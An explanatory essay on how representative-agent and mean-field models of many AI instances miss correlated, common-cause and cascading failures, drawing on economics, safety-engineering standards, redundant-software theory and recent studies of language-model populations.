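# When representative-agent models of many AI instances miss correlated and cascading failures

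## What a representative-agent model assumes

A representative-agent model predicts what a whole population will do from the behaviour of one typical or average member. The idea comes from economics, where Alfred Marshall invented a "representative firm" to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differed, as Hartley recounts in *The Origins of the Representative Agent* (1996). People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Organisations run many copies of a language model to answer customers, process documents and write code, and some of those copies have begun to interact. Someone has to predict how the copies will behave as a group, usually from evidence about one copy.

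An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model with its own context (its instructions, conversation and memory). Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. An instance that works as an agent also has software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, 2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and returns the results, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. Two agents can therefore look quite different and still run on the same weights.

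### Three practices under one name

People use "representative agent" loosely, for at least three practices that go wrong in different ways.

Extrapolating from tests of a single instance assumes that an instance behaves among others as it behaved alone. A developer might test one instance, find that it fails on one case in a hundred, and take that figure as a property of the deployment, without modeling the population at all. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption, reporting that coordination among language models can amplify a single model's leanings, reverse them, or create new ones. Willis and Leibo also found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) that assistants that each serve their own user can produce poor results for everyone at scale.

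A test that includes other agents will still mispredict how far a post spreads if it records only the proportion of each agent's contacts who shared it. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied networks in which each agent sees how many of its contacts have shared a post and then decides whether to share it too. Agents with many contacts responded differently from agents with few, even when the same proportion had shared, so three sharers among six contacts don't have the same effect as thirty among sixty.

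Another practice is to multiply an average agent's output by the size of the population. If the average instance sends two emails an hour, a thousand instances send two thousand. Where agents react to the state of the population, such as a price or a trending feed, the modeller feeds the population's average back into the average agent's decision and repeats the calculation. A representative-agent model with this feedback is called a *mean-field model*. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, revised 2026) describes the reduction as an interaction between a representative agent and a "mean field" that stands for everyone else. The reduction relies on each individual having a negligible influence on the total.

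The remaining practice uses one typical agent per group, such as each model version or each type of customer. Cont and Hu treat the ordinary representative-agent approach as the special case in which the whole population forms a single group. They bound how much the average player could gain by abandoning the strategy that the simplified game yields. The bound has two error terms: one from the finite population, which generally shrinks as groups get larger, and one from differences within a group, which may shrink as groups get smaller. They formulate the choice of groups as an optimisation problem that trades off these two errors.

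Neither term covers a hidden fault that affects a whole group at once. The set-up assumes that players act independently of one another given the current state. Dividing a deployment into finer groups accounts for differences between instances, but not for instances failing together for a reason missing from the model.

### Why modellers accept the simplification

The most obvious reason to use a representative agent is to save money and time. Itkin (2026) reports in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that one run of a thousand-agent society can take tens of dollars and tens of hours of calls to a language model, and a study of how behaviour changes with population size needs many runs. Itkin instead fits a statistical rule to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions and runs the society on a laptop. The rule stands in for every agent, and Itkin acknowledges that it can be right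 only to the extent that the average summarises the population.

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) studies networked agents that learn from their neighbours' actions. An exact analysis has to track all of their learning jointly, along with the correlations between neighbouring agents' actions, which is generally intractable for large populations. The mean-field approximation replaces each agent's local action probabilities with population averages, so a representative agent chooses each action with the average probability. The approximation drops the local correlations, which were a large part of what made the problem hard.

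The law of large numbers also supports using a representative agent, because independent individual variations tend to cancel in a large population. The typical error in the average of N independent draws is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many agents halve it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) tests this in simulations with between 250 and 64,000 agents per role. On a logarithmic scale, the error of the mean-field prediction fell with population size at slopes of −0.506 and −0.495, close to the −0.5 that the square-root law predicts. The paper's theorem requires agents to be independent given their shared conditions, and the paper lists shared model errors as a limitation that would break the proof, which is a large exception when the agents are copies of one model.

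### A thousand instances

Suppose a thousand instances are running and each fails on 1% of occasions. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures per occasion is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. Most occasions will therefore have between four and sixteen failures, and an operator who plans for ten will rarely be far off.

All thousand instances could instead have a single shared cause of failure, such as a faulty service they all rely on. If it takes every instance down on one occasion in a hundred, each instance still fails 1% of the time and the expected number of failures is still ten, but the standard deviation is now about 99.5. Nothing fails on the other 99 occasions, so there are never exactly ten failures.

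The average gives the correct expected cost in both cases, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. If each failure costs $100, the expected bill is $1,000 per occasion, and an insurer with enough occasions and enough reserves could base a premium on that figure. But the average is not enough to plan staffing. Suppose the operator can handle up to 29 failures at once. If instances fail independently, 30 or more fail on roughly one occasion in five million. With the shared cause, a thousand failures overwhelm the operator on one occasion in a hundred.

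No test of a single instance can distinguish these two cases, because each instance has the same 1% failure rate in both. Even with separate records from a thousand instances, someone would have to align them by time and check for failures that coincide.

The average can also hide that a population has several possible end states. With the shared cause, either no instances fail or a thousand do, so the average of ten matches neither outcome. The same problem can arise when nothing fails. Suppose that instances must settle on one of two file formats, that each instance tends to follow the others, and that each format wins half the time. The average instance uses each format half the time, but in every actual run nearly all instances end up using the same one.

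*Correlated failures* are failures that coincide more often than they would if each instance failed independently. Safety engineers use a slightly broader term, "dependent failure". exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes its definition as failures whose joint probability is not the simple product of their separate probabilities. If two instances each fail 1% of the time, both fail together one time in 10,000 if they are independent, but one time in 100 if a shared cause produces all their failures.

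### Common cause and contagion

Instances can fail together in two ways. A *common cause* is a shared source of failure, such as weights, training data, an input, an update or a provider, and it can affect instances that have no contact with each other. In a *cascade*, a failure or choice by some agents makes the same failure or choice more likely in others.

Car makers already distinguish cascading failures from common cause failures. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the international vocabulary for safety-related vehicle electronics, defines a cascading failure as one in which an element fails and then causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause. The standard does not count cascades as common cause failures, though it states that a cascade may be the root cause of one. Usage is less consistent in other fields. *On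 the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear industry, states that the term has no standard definition, although such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy for reliability.

ISO also defines common mode failure, in which elements fail in the same manner from a single cause. In its example, a system compares two temperature sensors and enters a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault. Two instances of one model that check each other's answers are vulnerable to the same problem.

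Contagion can occur in the thousand-instance example if the instances work in a hundred teams of ten, with each team sharing a working memory. If one instance fails, it corrupts the memory and causes its nine teammates to fail too. Each instance then fails 1% of the time even if it starts a failure only about 0.1% of the time, because the other failures spread from its teammates.

| How the thousand instances fail | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Chance of 30 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
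|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% | about 1 in 5 million | effectively zero |
| From one shared cause | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| By contagion within teams of ten | 10 | about 10 | 37% | 8% | effectively zero |

In the bottom row, thirty or more failures are eight times as likely under this contagion as under the shared cause, but a total collapse is impossible under the contagion. Knowing that failures are correlated is therefore not enough to tell how many instances will fail on a bad day.

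The remedies differ too. Separating the instances does nothing about a shared cause, because they were never in contact. An analyst needs to know how often the cause occurs and how many instances depend on it. Separating the teams does reduce contagion, lowering each instance's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. A model of contagion has to include which instances can affect which others, and how easily.

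Contagion can also make the predicted mean wrong. Failures can't spread from other instances to one that is tested alone, so the test will find a failure rate of 0.1%. Multiplying that rate by a thousand instances predicts an average of one failure per occasion, but the deployment will average ten. Predicting the mean correctly requires measuring the failure rate under the conditions in which the instances run.

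### Kirman's objection

Economists debated representative agents long before anyone ran thousands of language models. In the best-known critique, *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". He was criticising the practice in macroeconomics of treating all consumers as one person who maximises utility.

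Kirman thinks economists adopted the habit because of a mathematical problem. They wanted models in which individuals are rational and the economy has one stable equilibrium, to which it returns after a disturbance. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel showed that rational individuals do not guarantee such an equilibrium. Even if every consumer is perfectly well-behaved, only three weak properties are guaranteed for their combined demand: it varies continuously with prices, budgets balance, and only relative prices matter. Almost any pattern of demand with those properties is possible, including one with many unstable equilibria. Economists avoided this problem by assuming a single consumer.

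Kirman argues that the representative agent has no plausible formal justification, because a group of rational individuals need not behave like one rational individual. He adds that a representative who matches the group's choices today may react differently from the group when conditions change. For instance, new margin requirements in a stock market bind some traders but not others, so the old representative no longer represents the market. The representative's preferences may also be wrong. In an example by Michael Jerison, the representative prefers one of two situations while both of the people represented prefer the other.

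The last complaint, about evidence, is that many simple agents can jointly produce complicated movements that a single agent could match only with very odd characteristics. When a representative-agent model fails a test, nobody knows whether to blame the theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single agent. Later work supports this. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of differing households and tried to explain its totals by the decisions of one household. That household needed a non-concave or unstable utility function, which economists would not normally accept. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility.

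For AI instances, the point about changed conditions matters a good deal, because a new safety filter may alter the behaviour of some instances and not others. It also matters a good deal that it is hard to tell which assumption a failed prediction has refuted. The point about preferences matters little to someone counting failures.

The objection may still apply to copies of one model, even though they are far more alike than households. Kirman considers the equivalent defence in economics and rejects it, because consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can still generate badly behaved totals. Another of his examples, in which each consumer's demand jumps at some particular price, is a bigger problem for identical copies. Total demand stays smooth if the consumers differ, because the jumps fall at different prices, but it jumps if they are all the same. This is an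 analogy and proves nothing about language models, but it suggests that likeness makes a typical agent easier to find while making the population's behaviour more abrupt.

### The best case for the average

The weak defence of representative agents is that they are convenient. Kirman quotes the economist Arthur Lewbel, who called them an illegitimate way to ignore real aggregation problems and predicted that they would stay in use because they simplify so much work.

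A much better defence is that, for some questions, the average provides nearly all the information needed. The standard example is an economy that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled in 1998. Its households differ in wealth and cannot fully insure their incomes, so in principle each must know the entire distribution of wealth to forecast prices. Yet *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that a forecasting rule using only mean capital and the current state of the economy reaches an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

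Young (2005) recomputed the model and found that other features of the wealth distribution move independently of the mean, so a rule that forecasts prices well may provide little information about inequality. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025), aggregate consumption at a given level of productivity depends on the economy's history, because the wealth distribution shifts over time. This does not overturn the forecasting result, since the mean is itself a feature of that distribution.

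When Baumann and Starnini measured how language-model agents responded in their local network context, mean-field theory predicted the cascades in full simulations, including the tipping points. So average-based models can handle contagion among language-model agents too, at least in this setting, if the modeller has measured the right response.

The coefficients in Krusell and Smith's rule also change with the shock that hits the whole economy, so the common cause is already in the model. The same fix works for the thousand instances. If the average agent fails 0% of the time while the shared service works and 100% of the time while it is down, multiplying by a thousand gives the right number of failures in each state. But the modeller has to know that the instances share the service.

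## When one average agent predicts a large population

A modeller can forecast a population's next average by updating every agent separately and averaging the results, or by averaging the agents first and updating that average as though it were an agent. The second method is exact when both give the same answer, which Itkin writes as PΦ = Φ̂P. Here Φ moves the whole population forward one step, P takes the average, and Φ̂ moves the average forward one step.

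Suppose two agents read the same signal as 2 and 4, and each responds with the square of its reading. Their responses, 4 and 16, average 10. An average agent would read 3 and respond with 9, which is 1 too low. If the agents instead double their readings, their average response and the average agent's response are both 6. The two also match if both agents read the signal as 3, however curved their shared rule is. An average agent therefore gives the population's average response if the response is a straight-line function of the reading, or if every agent has the same reading.

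### Agents that all see the same number

Itkin proves the same-number case for a simple society in which each agent carries a quantity x, such as its savings. At each step an agent keeps a fraction a of x, adds a response f(g) to the population's average g, and adds some random noise. Averaging over all N agents gives:

next g = a·g + f(g) + average noise

Every agent sees the same g, so f(g) is the same for all of them and averaging does not change it. The average agent's forecast is exact in expectation, even if f is sharply curved. If the noise is independent between agents and has variance σ², the average noise has variance σ²/N, so the typical error falls as 1/√N.

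The proof makes two assumptions that may not hold in a deployment. First, an agent's next x must be a linear function of its current x. Otherwise, the gap from the squares example returns whenever agents hold different amounts of x. Second, the noise must be independent across agents, which it would not be if copies of one model shared errors.

### What the agents can see

Most simulated societies are less convenient than this. Itkin groups them by what each agent can see and uses that grouping to predict how well a *surrogate* (the fitted rule that stands in for each agent) will perform.

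With a global feed, such as an inflation rate or one trending list for everybody, the error falls as 1/√N, as in the proof.

When agents share a feed only within their own community, members of a community are misled together, so the number of independent errors is the number of communities, B, rather than the number of agents, N. A million agents in ten communities are therefore no easier to predict than a few thousand in ten communities. As N grows, the forecast error levels off at a floor, which falls as 1/√B if the response is close to linear. A modeller can correct the forecast by using one average agent per community.

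If copies of one model all misread a page in the same way, they behave like a single community (B = 1), and adding more copies doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

When agents get their feed from network neighbours, the error depends on who is connected to whom. Itkin illustrates this with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model characters in which a party invitation spread by word of mouth to 13 of them. In a surrogate version, the invitation reached 11.4 characters on average when each had about six acquaintances, about 7 with four and about 19 with ten. When every informed character could talk to everybody, all 25 heard. Itkin did not have the original acquaintance network, so the near-match at six partly reflects the choice of a plausible number. The fix is to track pairs of agents as well as averages. Measuring how agents respond in one big group doesn't help much, since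 Baumann and Starnini found that responses measured this way mispredict cascades even on networks where everyone has the same number of contacts.

The same platform can fall into different classes depending on its recommender. OASIS, a simulated social-media site, can show all users one leaderboard or give each community a feed based on its interests. In Itkin's surrogate version, the average agent's error fell nearly to zero with the leaderboard but did not fall below a certain level with the interest feeds. An operator who changes the recommender may therefore invalidate a forecasting method that worked before.

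A forecast that uses only today's average also misses the effect of memory. When Itkin asked the language model DeepSeek to update an attitude after a series of interactions, the current interaction had a weight of 0.27, and past interactions had 47% of that weight, mostly from the last few. Itkin suggests that the total error is at most the sum of three terms, for what agents see, their memory and the curvature of their responses, but describes this as an organising heuristic and does not prove it in general.

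### Curved responses and the limit on adding agents

The curvature term can be worked out. Suppose everyone is meant to see the same signal g, but each agent gets a slightly wrong reading of its own, g + δ. The misreadings δ average zero and have variance σ². Let A be the average response to a given reading. For small misreadings:

A(g + δ) ≈ A(g) + A′(g)·δ + ½A″(g)·δ²

Averaging over the population removes the middle term because δ averages zero. The last term becomes ½A″(g)σ² because δ² averages σ². This remaining bias is half the second derivative times the variance of the misreading. In the squares example, the second derivative is 2 and the variance of the readings is 1, so the bias is 1, the gap between 10 and 9.

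The bias depends on how widely the readings spread and not on how many agents there are. Adding agents reduces only the random part of the error, which has variance A′(g)²σ²/N. The random part and the bias are the same size at a population of:

N* = 4A′(g)² / (A″(g)²σ²)

Itkin calls this population size the knee. Adding agents reduces the forecast error at the usual 1/√N rate below the knee, but makes almost no difference well above it. Larger misreadings move the knee to a smaller population, and an exactly linear response has no knee.

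Itkin computes the knee for two responses taken from EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a language-model agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. The surrogate household has twelve fitted numbers, six for each decision. Its consumption response is nearly straight and has a knee of about 25,000 agents. Its work response levels off, so an optimistic misreading raises it by less than an equally pessimistic one lowers it, and the knee is only about 29. Itkin's formula for the expected error gives these values, as multiples of the floor that each response eventually reaches:

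| Agents | Work decision (knee about 29) | Consumption decision (knee about 25,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 3,200 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The floor for the work decision is 0.018, so the average agent's prediction of the number of workers is off by about 18 in an economy of 1,000 households and by about 18,000 in an economy of a million.

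The knee is a rough guide. When Itkin read it off the simulated errors for the same set of DeepSeek decisions, it was about 140 rather than 29. Itkin attributes the difference to an approximation in the second estimate and considers the two to agree within an order of magnitude.

All of this concerns a single step, but a simulation takes many. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. Itkin uses a standard result to bound the accumulated error. If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L). With ε = 0.018 and L = 0.9, that limit is 0.18. If L is 1, errors add up, and the bound reaches 0.36 after twenty steps. If L is 1.1, the bound after twenty steps is about 1.03, which is too large to be useful for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. A small one-step error is therefore reassuring in a society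 that tends to settle down, but much less so near a tipping point.

### Tests on EconAgent

EconAgent's published results include two patterns familiar from real economies. Inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low (the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.619), and output tends to be low when unemployment is high (Okun's law, with a correlation of −0.918).

Before using these patterns as tests, Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin flips and got an Okun correlation of −0.998, stronger than the one language models produced. Output in EconAgent is almost exactly a straight-line function of the number of people working, so it has to fall when unemployment rises. Reproducing Okun's law in this economy is therefore no evidence that a surrogate captures how households behave. The coin-flip check takes little computation, and anyone who judges a simulation by its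 realistic totals should run it.

The Phillips curve passes the check because EconAgent has no direct link from employment to wages. Itkin fitted the surrogate to a policy in which households work more when the price signal rises, and the simulated economy produced a Phillips correlation of −0.569 ± 0.138. The fit used only household decisions, not the correlation. A policy in which households did not respond to prices produced almost no correlation.

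The closeness to the published figure of −0.619 is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, because changing the population size alone can produce a range of values that includes it. The same fitted rule gives −0.29 with 20 households and −0.86 with 500, since averaging over more households brings out a weak common signal. The failure of the alternatives that Itkin tried is better evidence. Consumption that moves against the cycle reached only about −0.43, and labour that responds to employment had the wrong sign.

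When DeepSeek supplied the decisions, the correlation depended heavily on Itkin's prompt. With a plainly worded inflation figure, it was −0.43 without a reasoning step and −0.73 with one. With dramatic wording, it was +0.04 without reasoning and −0.66 with it. Sibling models given the reasoning prompt produced −0.78 and −0.84. Itkin concludes that no configuration robustly reproduces the published value. An average agent therefore represents one model under one prompt and must be refitted if either changes.

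### Tests of the classification

Itkin also tested the classification by giving a population of surrogates a global signal, private misreadings of it, or misreadings shared within communities. The private and community misreadings had the same variance and differed only in whether community members shared them. For the nearly linear consumption response, all five predictions held: the global and private errors fell as 1/√N, the community error stayed level as the number of agents grew, its floor fell as 1/√B, and using one average agent per community corrected the forecast.

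Two of the five predictions failed for the work response. The error from private misreadings stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking as N grew. Going from 5 communities to 80 divided the community floor by only 1.93, instead of the predicted four. Curvature explains both results. The bias calculated from the fitted curve is 0.018, and that bias implies a division by about 2.0. Itkin found this explanation after seeing the failures, though the calculation used no additional fitting.

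Itkin repeated the test with thirteen sets of decisions from models made by DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Three core predictions held on twelve of them: error averages out under a global feed, a community feed leaves an error floor, and using one average agent per community corrects this. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, where using an average agent per community reduced the error but did not meet the test's requirement of halving it by 3,200 agents. Whether private misreadings average out varied by model. The bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and the knee from about 100,000 agents down to about 140.

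These results come from a single-author preprint, and the populations in the feed tests consisted of fitted rules rather than live language models. The match between the predicted floor of 0.018 and the measured floor mainly confirms the mathematics for that curve. It can't show whether live instances would misread a signal together, because the experimenter decides which agents share a misreading. The paper describes the predictions as pre-registered, but Itkin acknowledges committing each one to the project's own repository together with its result, so readers can't verify from the record which came first. The thirteen sets also shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

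 They share one form of fitted rule and one test procedure, so a flaw in either would affect all of them.

### Comparison with recorded agents

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) compared fitted rules with 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. One rule used the population's average opinion, and another also used the opinions of each agent's neighbours. The second rule predicted individual agents better in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting.

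Forecasts of the group improved less consistently. On new questions, including the neighbours' opinions reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.047. When the network changed too, the interval included zero. Itkin identified one clear reversal after seeing the results. For Llama agents on subjective questions, including the neighbours' opinions made individual predictions better but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53, while a rule that ignored interaction had an error of 0.17.

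Good individual predictions can coexist with a bad group forecast partly because the surrogates choose independently at each step. Itkin splits the mismatch between real and simulated groups as follows:

group mismatch = dependence between agents + sum of individual mismatches

The mismatches are relative entropies, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The dependence term is zero only if the real agents' next moves are independent once their history is known. In the example of a thousand instances with one shared cause, a surrogate could give every instance the correct 1% chance of failure, making each individual mismatch zero, and still practically never produce a thousand failures at once. Itkin did not measure the dependence term in the recordings, so the term's share of the errors is unknown.

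In new runs with 16 to 128 agents, error did not fall uniformly as the population grew. Itkin states that these runs establish neither the 1/√N law nor an error floor, so the support for both still comes from theory and fitted agents. Extra detail did not always reduce error either. One rule used only two fitted probabilities, one for agents who currently agree and one for those who disagree. After three observed rounds of Qwen agents, its squared error was about a tenth of that of an adjusted rule that took agents' neighbours into account.

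The population size needed for an average agent to predict the outcome also varies. In simulations of agents settling on one of two words, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports that the outcome became predictable at between 2 and about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Below the threshold for a given model and pair of words, a population could settle on either word. *Indirect tipping* (2026) similarly reports that, in small populations, the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention can vary substantially between runs.

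### Dividing the population into groups

Agents can also differ in themselves, and not only in what they see. The theorem by Cont and Hu covers this case for strategic players. Written in terms of exploitability, a player's possible gain from changing strategy alone, it has this form:

average exploitability in the real game ≤ average exploitability in the simplified game + finite-population error + heterogeneity error

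One example is a market of N firms that make the same product. A fraction α of the firms pays c₁ for raw material and the rest pay c₂. The model replaces them with a single representative firm that pays the average cost. Its finite-population error shrinks as 1/√N. Its heterogeneity error is proportional to √(α(1 − α))·|c₁ − c₂|, the standard deviation of the cost across firms, and does not shrink as firms join.

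Using two representative firms removes the heterogeneity error, but each now stands for a smaller group. The finite-population error rises by a factor of √α + √(1 − α), which is at most about 1.41. The extra group is therefore a bad bargain in a small market and a good one in a large market. Cont and Hu show that the single firm has the larger error bound whenever N exceeds:

N* = C / (α(1 − α)(c₁ − c₂)²)

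C combines the constants specific to the market. Doubling the cost difference cuts this threshold to a quarter. Changing the mix from 50:50 to 95:5 raises it about fivefold, because a single average describes a lopsided population better than an even one. Like Itkin's knee, the threshold marks where an error that shrinks with N drops below one that doesn't. At that point the modeller gains more from describing how agents differ than from adding more of them.

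The same trade-off applies to more than two groups. Suppose the players differ in one characteristic, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K well-chosen groups, the heterogeneity error is proportional to 1/K, while the bound on the finite-population error grows as (K/N)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a player's state and action (three or more). Balancing the two suggests using about N^(1/(d+1)) groups. Ignoring constants, that is about ten groups for 10,000 players and d = 3. Cont and Hu present this scaling as suggested by the bounds, not as a precise theorem. In very large populations, choosing the groups amounts to K-means clustering, a standard method that keeps group members as close as possible to their group's average.

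The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so a larger bound does not prove that a model is less accurate. The bound averages differences in the players' rewards over the population, but for differences in how their circumstances evolve, it uses the single most unusual player. One such player can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole population.

### Rare and extreme outcomes

Even a tight guarantee on the average may permit a bad result for an individual player. Cont and Hu point out that low average exploitability is a weaker condition than low exploitability for every player. If 999 players out of a thousand have nothing to gain by deviating and one could gain 10 units, the average exploitability is only 0.01 units.

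A simulation can also miss extreme events when its agents behave realistically. Published results from TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with language-model investors, include fat tails, meaning that extreme price movements are far more common than in a bell curve. Itkin fitted a simple trader to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and it followed trends, copied its peers and sold its winners, as expected. But in a basic market its returns stayed close to a bell curve, with an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of about zero. When Itkin made prices react more strongly to trades, the same trader produced an excess kurtosis above 7. No amount of data on individual decisions would have included this property of the market.

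The choice of score can also hide rare outcomes. In an example from Itkin, a group ends in unanimous agreement (+1) nine times out of ten and unanimous disagreement (−1) the rest of the time. Forecasting the true average of 0.8 gives an expected absolute error of 0.36, while forecasting certain agreement gives only 0.20, so absolute error favors the forecast that rules out disagreement. Squared error favors the average, at 0.36 against 0.40, but a result of 0.8 never happens. Itkin therefore also uses a score that compares the whole forecast distribution with what occurred. The forecast with the best expected score assigns disagreement a 10% probability.

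## Why instances of the same or similar models fail on the same cases

The 1/√N law requires independent errors, but copies of one model share most of the possible causes of error. Models with different weights share some of these causes too, so running several of them gives less protection than the same number of models with independent errors would.

### What instances share

Instances of one model have the same weights, so instances that read the same text draw their answers from the same probability distribution. If a particular wrong answer has a 95% chance under that distribution, about 95 of every 100 instances will give it.

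Models with different weights can still be trained in similar ways. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods, and often build a new model from an older one. A false claim that is common on the web can therefore end up in models from competing companies.

Operators add another common cause of failure when they give every instance the same prompt and tools. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found the effect of prompts by accident. They had teams of agents estimate quantities, and for some models the prompt varied between runs. With Qwen3-8B, teammates' errors on a question correlated at 0.65, but the correlation nearly disappeared once the researchers subtracted each run's average error. In the same experiment, a shared tool that passed answers between agents misread some numbers in scientific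 notation. As a result, an agent received a figure its teammate had not written in 22.5% of single-model teams. Mixing models did not protect against this, as it happened in 32.6% of mixed teams.

Instances may also fail on the same cases because they depend on the same retrieved evidence or lack the same document. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Two of the hardest questions were about a 2014 resolution whose text was not in the prompt. All fifteen models missed one, and fourteen missed the other.

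An update or fault at a provider simultaneously affects every instance that depends on it. Operators can easily overlook this dependence. Manrique and colleagues tested models from twelve providers but accessed all of them through one gateway, OpenRouter, so a fault there could have affected every answer.

### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s. To protect a critical system against bugs, several teams can write the same program separately, and the system then takes a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing the programs separately does not justify assuming that they fail independently, an assumption engineers often make about hardware parts.

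They give each input x its own failure probability, θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on x. For AI instances, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen instance fails on case x. The argument then takes three steps:

1. A case x arrives, and two instances both receive it.
2. Given the case, the instances produce their answers independently, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
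3. Averaging over all cases, weighted by how often they occur, gives the chance that both fail on a random case.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both instances fail if their failures are independent. The second can't be negative, so two instances fail together at least as often as independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ is the same for every case that can occur. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) think real programs probably never meet this condition.

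Suppose an instance fails on 10% of cases on average. The table compares three ways of spreading those failures over the cases.

| Failure probability of each case | Squared mean | Variance | Two instances both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every case | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 50% on a tenth of cases, 5.6% on the rest | 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 100% on a tenth of cases, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

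If the failures are spread evenly across cases, a second instance cuts the chance of an undetected failure from 10% to 1%, assuming that one correct answer is enough to detect the failure, but it leaves the chance at 10% if the failures are all in the same tenth of the cases. When the first instance has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 10% in the top row, 28% in the middle row and 100% in the bottom row. A tester has to run each case several times to tell the rows apart.

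Voting can raise the failure rate on a hard case. If each instance fails on it 70% of the time, a majority of three fails 78% of the time. Extra voters help only on cases that an instance usually gets right.

The bottom row also describes instances with no randomness. If the operator gives every instance an identical context and the software always selects the most probable answer, each case has a failure probability of 0 or 1. All the instances therefore succeed or fail together on each case, whatever the average error rate.

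### Hundreds of answers to the same question

Popov and Littlewood call the Eckhardt and Lee model essentially conceptual because its parameters are hard to estimate. Estimating them for conventional software would mean paying hundreds of teams to write the same program, which nobody does. But researchers can run a language model on the same question hundreds of times at little cost, so they can measure how failures vary from case to case.

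Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference drinks. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from fifteen openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1, and split each error into three parts:

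error = model's overall bias + model's error on this question + deviation of this answer

The deviations of teammates were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. This supports the second step of the Eckhardt and Lee argument, that sampling is independent given the case. But all of a model's answers to a question share that model's error on it, and this shared error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance.

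Let μ be the overall bias, A the variance of the question-level errors and B the average variance of the deviations. The expected squared error of an average of N answers is:

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. The error of a team of thirty was a median of 1.7% lower than a single agent's, and never more than 5.4% lower. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Measured by squared error, a team of thirty was about as accurate as 1.1 independent agents.

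When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models, the spread of answers grew more than fourfold. The error of ten-agent teams changed by about 1% at most, because the answers still centered on the same wrong value.

Different models also erred in the same direction. All fifteen tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around two million. That tendency explained a median of only 17% of the question-level variance. With it removed, two models' average errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all have this effect. The key can't be the main source, because removing the 5.5% of questions that their audit flagged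 as possibly having wrong answers changed the shared error by about 5%.

The figure of 1.1 may not apply to the leading commercial models, because the study did not include them and switched off extended reasoning. It also found that averaging helped more where a model's answers varied more. On a small set of questions about counting objects in containers, a team of thirty instances of one model reduced the model's error by 21.7%.

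### Different models, same wrong answers

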